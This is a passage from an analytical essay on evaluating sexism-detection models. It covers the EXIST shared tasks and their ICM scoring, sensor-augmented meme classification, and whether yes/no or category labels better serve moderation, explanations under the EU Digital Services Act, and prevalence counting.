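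Missing a sexist post can lower macro-F1 slightly less than assigning it the wrong type, because "not sexist" is often the largest class and one more false positive matters less in a large class. For example, if a class has 80 correct predictions, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, another false positive lowers its F1 from 0.800 to 0.796. If all three counts were ten times as large, F1 would fall only to 0.7996.

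### The Information Contrast Measure

EXIST ranks systems by the Information Contrast Measure (ICM), which Amigó and Delgado designed for categories arranged in levels. It starts from the information content (IC) of a label, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability in the gold data. A label that applies to half of all posts has 1 bit, one that applies to a quarter has 2 bits, and one that applies to an eighth has 3. For a system's labels *s* and gold labels *g*,

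ICM(*s*, *g*) = 2 IC(*s*) + 2 IC(*g*) − 3 IC(*s* ∪ *g*)

where *s* ∪ *g* contains every label in either set.

Suppose the gold label is objectification, which has 3 bits of information content. Stereotyping has 2 bits, and "sexist" and "not sexist" have 1 bit each. To combine two labels, Plaza and colleagues' formula, adapted from Amigó and Delgado's, adds their bits and subtracts the information content of their closest shared parent. Objectification and stereotyping both imply "sexist", so the formula subtracts 1 bit to avoid counting it twice, which leaves 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 bits. Objectification and "not sexist" have no informative parent in common, so their total is 3 + 1 = 4 bits.

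| System's answer | IC(*s*) | IC(*s* ∪ *g*) | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectification | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Objectification and stereotyping | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sexist, with no type | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Stereotyping | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| No answer | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Not sexist | 1 | 4 | −4 |

The order is sensible. An extra category lowers the score a little, a wrong type lowers it more, and missing the sexism altogether lowers it most. This order depends on the rule about shared parents, because without it "stereotyping" would score −5, below "not sexist".

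But the order depends on how common the categories are. If the wrong type applied to only one post in 32, its information content would be 5 bits, and choosing it would score 2 × 5 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 7 = −5. A system that recognised the sexism but chose this rare wrong type would then score lower than one that missed the sexism. A wrong type scores higher than "not sexist" only if its information content is less than the information content of "not sexist" plus three times that of "sexist", which is 4 bits in this example. Plaza and colleagues want a measure that always treats the miss as the worse error, but ICM does so only when the wrong type isn't too rare.

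### Normalised and soft scores

The highest possible ICM differs between tasks, so Plaza and colleagues also report a normalised score. A perfect system gets 1 and a system that assigns no labels gets 0, as does anything worse:

normalised ICM = (ICM + *G*) / 2*G*

*G* is the average information content of the gold labels, which is also the ICM of a perfect system.

On a yes/no task with equal classes, chance performance gives a normalised score of 0.25, not 0.5. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −2, so a coin flip averages −0.5, which normalises to 0.25. A system must be right two-thirds of the time to reach 0.5.

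ICM-Soft compares the probability a system gives each label with the share of annotators who chose it. Information content is calculated for a category and a share of votes together, and is higher the less often the category gets at least that share. Plaza and colleagues estimate how often this happens by fitting a normal curve to the shares in the data.

Suppose objectification gets an average share of 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A share of 0.5 or more has a probability of about 0.04, or 4.6 bits, while a share of 0.15 or more has a probability of one half, or 1 bit. If half the annotators chose objectification for a post, a system that also assigns it 0.5 scores 4.6, leaving the other labels aside. A system that assigns it 0.15 scores 2 × 1 + 2 × 4.6 − 3 × 4.6 = −2.6. The last term uses 4.6 because the combined set takes the higher of the two shares.

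A system that gives objectification a share of 1 does much worse. It scores −7.2, lower than the −4.6 for not mentioning the category at all, because a share of 1 is so unusual that it carries about 16.5 bits. ICM-Soft therefore severely penalizes overconfidence about rare categories. A program that assigned the rarest category to every EXIST 2025 meme with certainty scored −50.

### The best results in 2025

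The table gives the top normalised ICM in each EXIST 2025 task. The baseline always gives the most common answer, and "gap closed" is how far the best system got from that baseline towards a perfect score. The F1 is for the same system, calculated on the "yes" class in the yes/no tasks and averaged over classes in the others. The last column is the best normalised ICM-Soft, usually from a different system.

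| Task | Best ICM | Baseline | Gap closed | F1 | Best ICM-Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, yes/no | 0.84 | 0.28 | 78% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Tweets, intention | 0.66 | 0.19 | 58% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Tweets, categories | 0.65 | 0.13 | 60% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Memes, yes/no | 0.69 | 0.29 | 56% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Memes, intention | 0.58 | 0.14 | 51% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Memes, categories | 0.51 | 0.07 | 47% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
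| Videos, yes/no | 0.60 | 0.29 | 44% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Videos, intention | 0.50 | 0.22 | 36% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Videos, categories | 0.38 | 0.19 | 23% | 0.27 | 0.16 |

A version of the language model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately for each task, had the best ICM in all three tweet tasks. Plaza and colleagues conclude from the distance between the best runs and a perfect score that tasks get harder with more classes, several labels per post or categories arranged in levels. This pattern is less clear when the baselines are taken into account. On memes, the best system's score is 0.11 lower for intention than for yes/no, but it closes only 5 points less of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. On tweets, the best system closed slightly more of that gap on five overlapping categories than on intention, where the classes exclude each other. Yes/no still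 has the best result in each medium.

The type of content affected scores about as much as the type of label. With roughly equal classes, the yes/no scores correspond to about 89% correct answers on tweets, 80% on memes and 74% on videos. The best system for categorising tweets also had a higher normalised ICM than the best yes/no system for videos.

The lead on tweets looks smaller than this in F1, probably because of the tied posts. A perfect system's ICM on the yes/no tweets implies that about 46% of the scored tweets are sexist. A program that always answered "yes" should therefore have an F1 of 0.63, but the published figure is 0.57. Keeping tweets without a gold label in the F1 calculation and counting them as false positives would explain the gap. The same discrepancy appears for memes and nearly vanishes for videos, which have few ties. F1 scores for tweets and memes are therefore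 probably too low relative to those for videos.

For video categories, a system's rank can depend heavily on the measure. The system with the best ICM had a macro-F1 of only 0.27, while the one with the best macro-F1, 0.39, came 13th on ICM, possibly because ICM favors systems that are cautious about rare categories, whereas macro-F1 gives every category equal weight. In the soft version of this task, only eight runs, from four teams, beat a program that labeled every video "not sexist" with complete certainty.

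Scores on tweets have also levelled off. The best ICM-Soft score for categories rose from −2.32 in 2023 to −1.18 in 2024 and −1.10 in 2025. The best yes/no score went from 0.90 to 1.09 and then 1.06 over the same years. Plaza and colleagues suspect that systems are approaching the limit of what this dataset allows, since all three editions used the same tweets.

### EXIST in 2026, and data from people's bodies

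EXIST 2026 dropped the tweets and kept the memes and videos. It received 1,306 runs, 939 of them on memes, from 122 teams. Chaviaras and colleagues entered all six tasks. Their best normalised ICM on memes was 0.53 for yes/no, 0.39 for intention and 0.31 for categories. On videos, it was 0.54, 0.49 and 0.38. These are one team's results and don't show how good the best systems were. The team's meme scores are well below the best of 2025, while its score for video categories is level with that year's best.

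Chaviaras and colleagues write that their system did better on intention and categories than on the yes/no task for memes. They mean that it ranked higher among the entries, although its scores on intention and categories were lower. Comparing systems by rank avoids the problem of different chance levels, since every entrant faces the same task, but a good rank may only mean that the other entries were weak.

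EXIST 2026 added sensor data. The organisers recorded people's eye movements, heart rate and EEG (electrical activity of the brain, measured at the scalp) as they looked at the memes and videos, hoping to capture reactions that people don't express in their labels. Chaviaras and colleagues used these signals but didn't compare results with and without them, so their scores don't show whether the signals helped.

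Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026), in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, did make that comparison. They recorded eight people with eye-tracking and eight with EEG while showing them the 3,984 training memes. All 16 also wore a heart-rate monitor, and at least two people saw each meme. The basic model used each meme's text and a vision-language model's description of the meme. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random meme with the label above a random one without it.

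| Input | Yes/no | Intention | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and description | 0.768 | 0.628 | 0.782 |
| Plus EEG | 0.783 | 0.634 | 0.779 |
| Plus EEG, eye-tracking and heart rate | 0.794 | 0.655 | 0.784 |

The signals helped a little with the yes/no and intention tasks and hardly at all with categories. Arcos and colleagues describe all these improvements as statistically significant, but that is hard to accept for the categories, where the gain was 0.002 and the standard deviation between test folds was about 0.02.

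They put more weight on the F1 for misogyny and non-sexual violence, which rose from 0.259 to 0.327. But by their count only 51 memes have this as their majority label, about ten in each of the five test folds, so a few memes could account for the change.

It is also unclear what the signals measured. People spent an average of 13.7 seconds on non-sexist memes, 15.8 on directly sexist ones and 17.6 on those that criticise sexism. Arcos and colleagues interpret the longer times as a sign of greater mental effort, but they didn't control for the amount of text or the complexity of the picture, and critical memes may simply take longer to read. Heart rate had no significant effect. Even if the gains are real, the system can use such signals for a new meme only after people wearing sensors have looked at it.

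The basic model's AUC was no lower for categories than for yes/no, despite the fall in other scores between framings. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the number or size of the classes. But AUC only measures how well a model ranks memes, so a model with a good AUC can still assign many wrong labels if its thresholds are badly set.

### Scoring both kinds of model on the same question

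To compare the label formats fairly, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once on yes/no labels and once on categories. They would then convert the category predictions to yes/no and score both versions on the same test set, including harmless posts.

Converting a multi-class model's output to a binary label using only its top category can miss sexist posts. Suppose the model gives a sexist post 0.40 for "not sexist", 0.35 for derogation and 0.25 for animosity. The top category is "not sexist", so the post counts as a miss, even though the two sexist categories add up to 0.60. A multi-label model's probabilities can't simply be added, because categories can occur together. Instead, a post could be labelled sexist if any category passes a threshold chosen on the development posts.

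Both models should also flag the same number of test posts, since a model that flags more will usually find more sexism whatever its labels. Researchers could then compare recall for each kind of sexism over several training runs.

The closest published experiment is *Beyond Binary* (Chen and Qi, 2025). It replaced EXIST's yes/no labels for tweets with seven classes, trained a language model to predict the class, and converted the predictions back to yes/no. But the classes represent how many of six annotators voted "yes", not types of sexism. A tweet with four votes might be a mild stereotype or an ambiguous threat.

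Chen and Qi consider the seven classes highly effective, but they didn't train the same model on yes/no labels for comparison. Their best runs came 24th of 65 on soft labels and 83rd of 158 on hard labels in the overall results that Plaza and colleagues published. Chen and Qi report ninth and twelfth place, apparently on a subset of the tweets. The same model might have done worse with two classes, so its middling result on hard labels doesn't show that the seven classes failed.

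Chaviaras and colleagues tested a related idea, using categories as clues for the yes/no decision. They used a small language model to check each meme for stereotyping, objectification and misogyny, and gave the results to their detector along with its other inputs. The clues made little difference to detection. In development, these three clues raised ICM-Soft on the yes/no task from −0.473 to −0.448, while ten clues covering both intention and categories lowered it to −0.505. On the official test, the version with three clues had a slightly better soft score than the version with none (−0.463 against −0.475) but a slightly worse hard score (0.051 against 0.061).

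EXIST's organisers may already have the data for a rough version of the fair test. In 2025, teams submitted 158 yes/no runs and 130 category runs with hard labels for the same test tweets. The category task also allows "not sexist" as an answer, so the organisers could convert those runs to yes/no and score them without training a new model. Most pairs of runs differ in more than their labels, so the most informative pairs would come from teams that used the same model and training tweets for both tasks.

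## Which labels moderation, explanation and measurement need

Models score lower on categories than on yes/no labels, but a category can be more useful if it changes what someone does. Threats, for example, can need a different response than other sexist posts do. In the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Services Act, Article 18 requires companies that host users' content to promptly inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

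### When sorting a queue pays

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 posts, and 90 of them are threats that need urgent review. That is about the share of threats among the sexist posts in the EDOS test set. With only a yes/no label, moderators can't tell which flagged posts to read first, so the average threat is about 500th in the queue.

Suppose a second model picks out likely threats. It finds 77 of the 90 and wrongly picks 13 other posts, for an F1 of 0.86, the same as Alajmi and Pergola's debate system on threats. If moderators read those 90 posts first and the rest in random order, the average threat moves up to about 117th. The 13 missed threats move back slightly, to about 545th on average. If moderators eventually read every post, reordering helps as long as the model does better than chance.

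The result changes if urgent review costs more than ordinary review. Suppose it costs an extra €5 per post, and each threat left in the ordinary queue does €50 or €500 of harm (all invented figures). With only a yes/no label, the platform has to give urgent review to every flagged post or to none.

| Harm per delayed threat | Urgent review for none | Urgent review for all 1,000 | Urgent review for the 90 picked posts |
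|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €4,500 | €5,000 | €1,100 |
| €500 | €45,000 | €5,000 | €6,950 |

At €50, sorting is by far the cheapest option. If the number of false alarms stayed at 13, sorting would save money until the model missed 89 of the 90 threats. At €500, it stops saving money at the tenth missed threat, a miss rate of about 11%. The model in the example misses 14%, so the platform would do better to ignore it and review everything urgently.

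If the model's probabilities are realistic, the platform can use them instead of relying on the model's single best guess. At €500, urgent review is worth €5 for any post with more than a 1% chance of being a threat. A multi-class label omits these probabilities, so a post with a 0.55 probability of derogation and a 0.40 probability of being a threat is labelled only "derogation". *ALTO* includes a prompt with the same limitation, which tells a language model to assign only the dominant type of abuse.

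Sorting the queue only requires separating threats from everything else, which a second yes/no detector could do. Confusing stereotypes with insults would not affect the sorting. Confusing threats of harm with incitement, as the best EDOS systems often did, would not matter either, because both need urgent review. Macro-F1 over 11 kinds of sexism penalizes both mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how well a model would sort this queue.

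The example is somewhat optimistic because a real queue would also contain the first detector's false alarms, some of which the second model might classify as threats.

### Whether a category explains a decision

Kirk and colleagues wanted finer labels partly so that users could understand and challenge moderation decisions. They thought the category and kind explain why a post is sexist. One can object that a category name shows only what the model predicted, not why.

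Suppose a platform removes the post "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" and tells its author that it was a "backhanded gendered compliment". If the platform includes the definition, this label is more informative than "sexist" because the author learns that the platform objects to praise that implies weakness. But the label doesn't show which words led to the decision. The model may have learned only that "women" and "cherished" often occur together in sexist posts. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge other ways to explain a decision, such as marking the relevant words or spelling out the implied stereotype.

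A category can still help someone appeal. If a platform removed the woman's report of the "pleasing to the eye" remark and labelled it a backhanded compliment, she would know what to dispute and could reply that she was quoting a co-worker. She still wouldn't know from the label why the model failed to account for the quotation.

The category also has to be right. On average, the ten best EDOS systems chose the wrong one of 11 kinds for about 40% of the sexist test posts. A platform that used such labels as explanations would often give a wrong reason for a correct decision. The post's author might then successfully dispute the reason even though the post was sexist.

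Categories can also define sexism in a prompt without appearing in the answer. *SafeSpeech* (2025) describes a tool for analysing abusive conversations. The tool's default prompt lists the four EDOS categories and all 11 kinds, but the model only has to answer whether a conversation contains "content about sexism", so a user who gets a "yes" doesn't learn which kind the model found.

### Written justifications

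A justification of a sentence or two can explain more about a post than a category name. De Grazia and colleagues compared justifications by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with human ones for 100 FineMuSe videos. They included all 51 videos labelled as ironic or humorous, so the sample was probably harder than the dataset as a whole.

Three expert annotators each wrote justifications of 35 to 50 words for 35 videos. They then rated human and model justifications from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and didn't rate videos they had written about themselves. They rated three qualities:

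- **Relevance:** whether the justification addresses the video and its label
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it gives beyond repeating the content
- **Groundedness:** whether the video supports its claims

One annotator rated the human justifications significantly higher for relevance. The other two rated the model's justifications slightly higher for relevance, and the human justifications mostly scored higher on informativeness, but none of these differences was significant. Groundedness scores did not differ significantly either.

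De Grazia and colleagues conclude that language models can produce explanations comparable in quality to human ones. That is plausible, but a study with only three raters could easily miss a modest difference.

One of their examples is an ironic video about "male privileges". The human justification lists the video's claims, including that men do riskier jobs, retire later and often lose custody of their children. Claude's justification is that the video minimises structural inequalities and reinforces stereotypes about work and family. To check the decision, a user could look in the video for the claims the human justification lists, but Claude's does more to explain why those claims might be sexist.

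The ratings measure how well a justification fits the video, not whether it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. Claude could have relied on a few hashtag-like phrases and still written a sensible argument. That argument may be enough for a user deciding whether to appeal, but a developer trying to fix a mistake needs to know what caused it. Biased explanations may also mislead the people who judge the content, according to a study of GPT-3 that De Grazia and colleagues cite.

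### Reasons under EU law

Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting companies to send users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must include the legal or contractual ground, why the post falls under it, the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools and how to appeal.

A category can supply the ground, but its name alone doesn't seem to meet the separate requirement to explain why that ground applies. The article doesn't require a detailed taxonomy of sexism. If a platform's terms contain a single rule against sexism, a yes/no detector can identify the ground. If the terms have separate rules for threats and demeaning stereotypes, the platform needs to know which rule the post broke.

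Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the public DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists 16 categories, and platforms must choose one for each statement. They can add further categories and keywords. The scheme is therefore multi-class by default, with an optional multi-label part.

One of the 16 categories is "cyber violence against women". The keywords that mention women, girls or gender cover:

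- harassment and stalking of women
- bullying of girls
- illegal incitement to violence and hatred against women
- sharing intimate material or deepfakes of women without consent
- gendered disinformation
- trafficking in women and girls

No keyword mentions sexism or misogyny. A threat against women fits the list fairly well, but a backhanded compliment would probably have to go under "discrimination" or "not captured by any other keyword". On 1 July 2025, the Commission replaced a general keyword for gender-based violence with several narrower ones. Researchers can merge the new keywords to approximate the old one, but they can't sort the older statements into the new types.

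The database shows how platforms report their decisions but little about the detectors behind them. In August 2026, the European Commission reported on the database's front page that it held about 3.7 billion statements from the previous 180 days, with 42% of decisions fully automated. The most common category was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Platforms must record whether they used automation, but the schema has no field for the labels their models produced. A statement about a sexist post therefore doesn't show whether the post was found by a yes/no detector or one with more specific labels.

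Outsiders can't check the categories against the posts either, because the database doesn't contain the moderated content (European Commission, *General FAQ*). *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the category is therefore the main public clue to which rule a platform enforced. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined 25 real statements, one per platform, but used the database entries rather than the messages sent to users, so the quality of the explanations users receive is still unclear.

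Some of the missing information is about the targets of sexism rather than its types. *Tackling cyber violence against women and girls*, from the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), reports that platforms lack data on cyber violence broken down by sex, which makes it hard to assess how much of this violence affects women.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on gender-based violence at least once a year. In its *Policy Paper on the Digital Services Act and digital gender-based violence* (2026), the German campaign group Frauen gegen Gewalt examined such assessments from Instagram, TikTok and others, and argues that they systematically play down this violence. Better labels would help platforms measure the violence only if the platforms also knew how often the labels were wrong.

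### Counting types of sexism

A model can overcount a rare category and undercount a common one, even with the same error rates for both. Suppose a sample of 10,000 posts contains 100 threats, and a model finds 80% of them but mislabels 2% of the other posts as threats. It labels 80 real threats and 198 other posts as threats, a total of 278, which is nearly three times the true number. For a category that applies to 4,000 of the posts, the same error rates give 3,200 correct labels and 120 false ones, a total of 3,320, which is 17% too low.

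Researchers who know both error rates can correct the count. The share of posts that the model reports is

reported share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the threats, this is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 100 posts in 10,000.

Uncorrected trends are misleading too. If the number of threats doubled to 200, the model's count would rise from 278 to 356, so a 100% increase would look like 28%.

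For a rare category, the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens when researchers assume a rate of 2% but the real rate is different. The true number of threats is 100 in every row.

| Real false-alarm rate | Threats the model reports | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 179 | −27 |
| 2% | 278 | 100 |
| 2.5% | about 328 | about 163 |

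Estimating the false-positive rate precisely takes many test posts. If researchers measure a 2% rate on 1,000 posts without threats, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the corrected share of threats a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% share they are trying to measure. With 10,000 such posts, the margin falls to about 0.35 points.

The error rates also have to hold for the posts being counted. A false-alarm rate measured on EDOS, which draws on Gab and anti-feminist forums, may be wrong for a cooking forum. Even if the error rates stay the same, precision falls when abuse is rarer. At the low end of the estimate that Kirk and colleagues cite, 0.1% of posts are abusive. In a million posts at that rate, a model with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag 800 of the 1,000 abusive posts and wrongly flag 19,980 others. Only about 4% of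 the flagged posts would be abusive.

Exclusive categories also take posts from one another, so researchers need to know how often the model confuses each pair. The ten best EDOS systems labelled 20% of derogation as animosity and 29% of animosity as derogation. Suppose these are a model's only mistakes. With *D* posts of derogation and *A* of animosity, it reports

derogation = 0.80*D* + 0.29*A*

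animosity = 0.20*D* + 0.71*A*

If there are 500 posts of each kind one month, the model labels 545 as derogation and 455 as the other kind. If the true numbers are 300 and 700 the next month, it labels 443 and 557, so a fall of 200 in derogation looks like a fall of 102. Solving the two equations recovers the true counts. With 11 kinds there would be 11 equations, and the rates for the rarest kinds would come from very few test posts, such as the 14 for condescending explanations in EDOS.

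Researchers who use multi-label classification can correct each category's count separately with the earlier formula. To count how often two categories occur together, they also need to know how often the model gets the pair right. If they only want the total amount of sexism, they can use a binary classifier and correct its count with two error rates.

### Sorting accounts of sexism

Every account that Parikh and colleagues labelled would get the same yes/no label. The website might use such a label to remove spam, but it wouldn't help a researcher find accounts of workplace harassment or a campaign group find reports of stalking.

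One category per account would help, but searches would miss many relevant accounts, because the average account has about two categories. For example, a search for workplace sexism wouldn't return an account of a threat at work labelled only "threats". Multi-label categories suit this task better, because the same account can appear in several searches.

People who read every flagged account can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose 39 of 1,000 accounts describe threats, the same proportion as in the training data. If a model finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a reader can find 31 threats by reading about 127 accounts. But anyone who used the number of flagged accounts as a count of threats, without correcting it, would report more than three times the true number.
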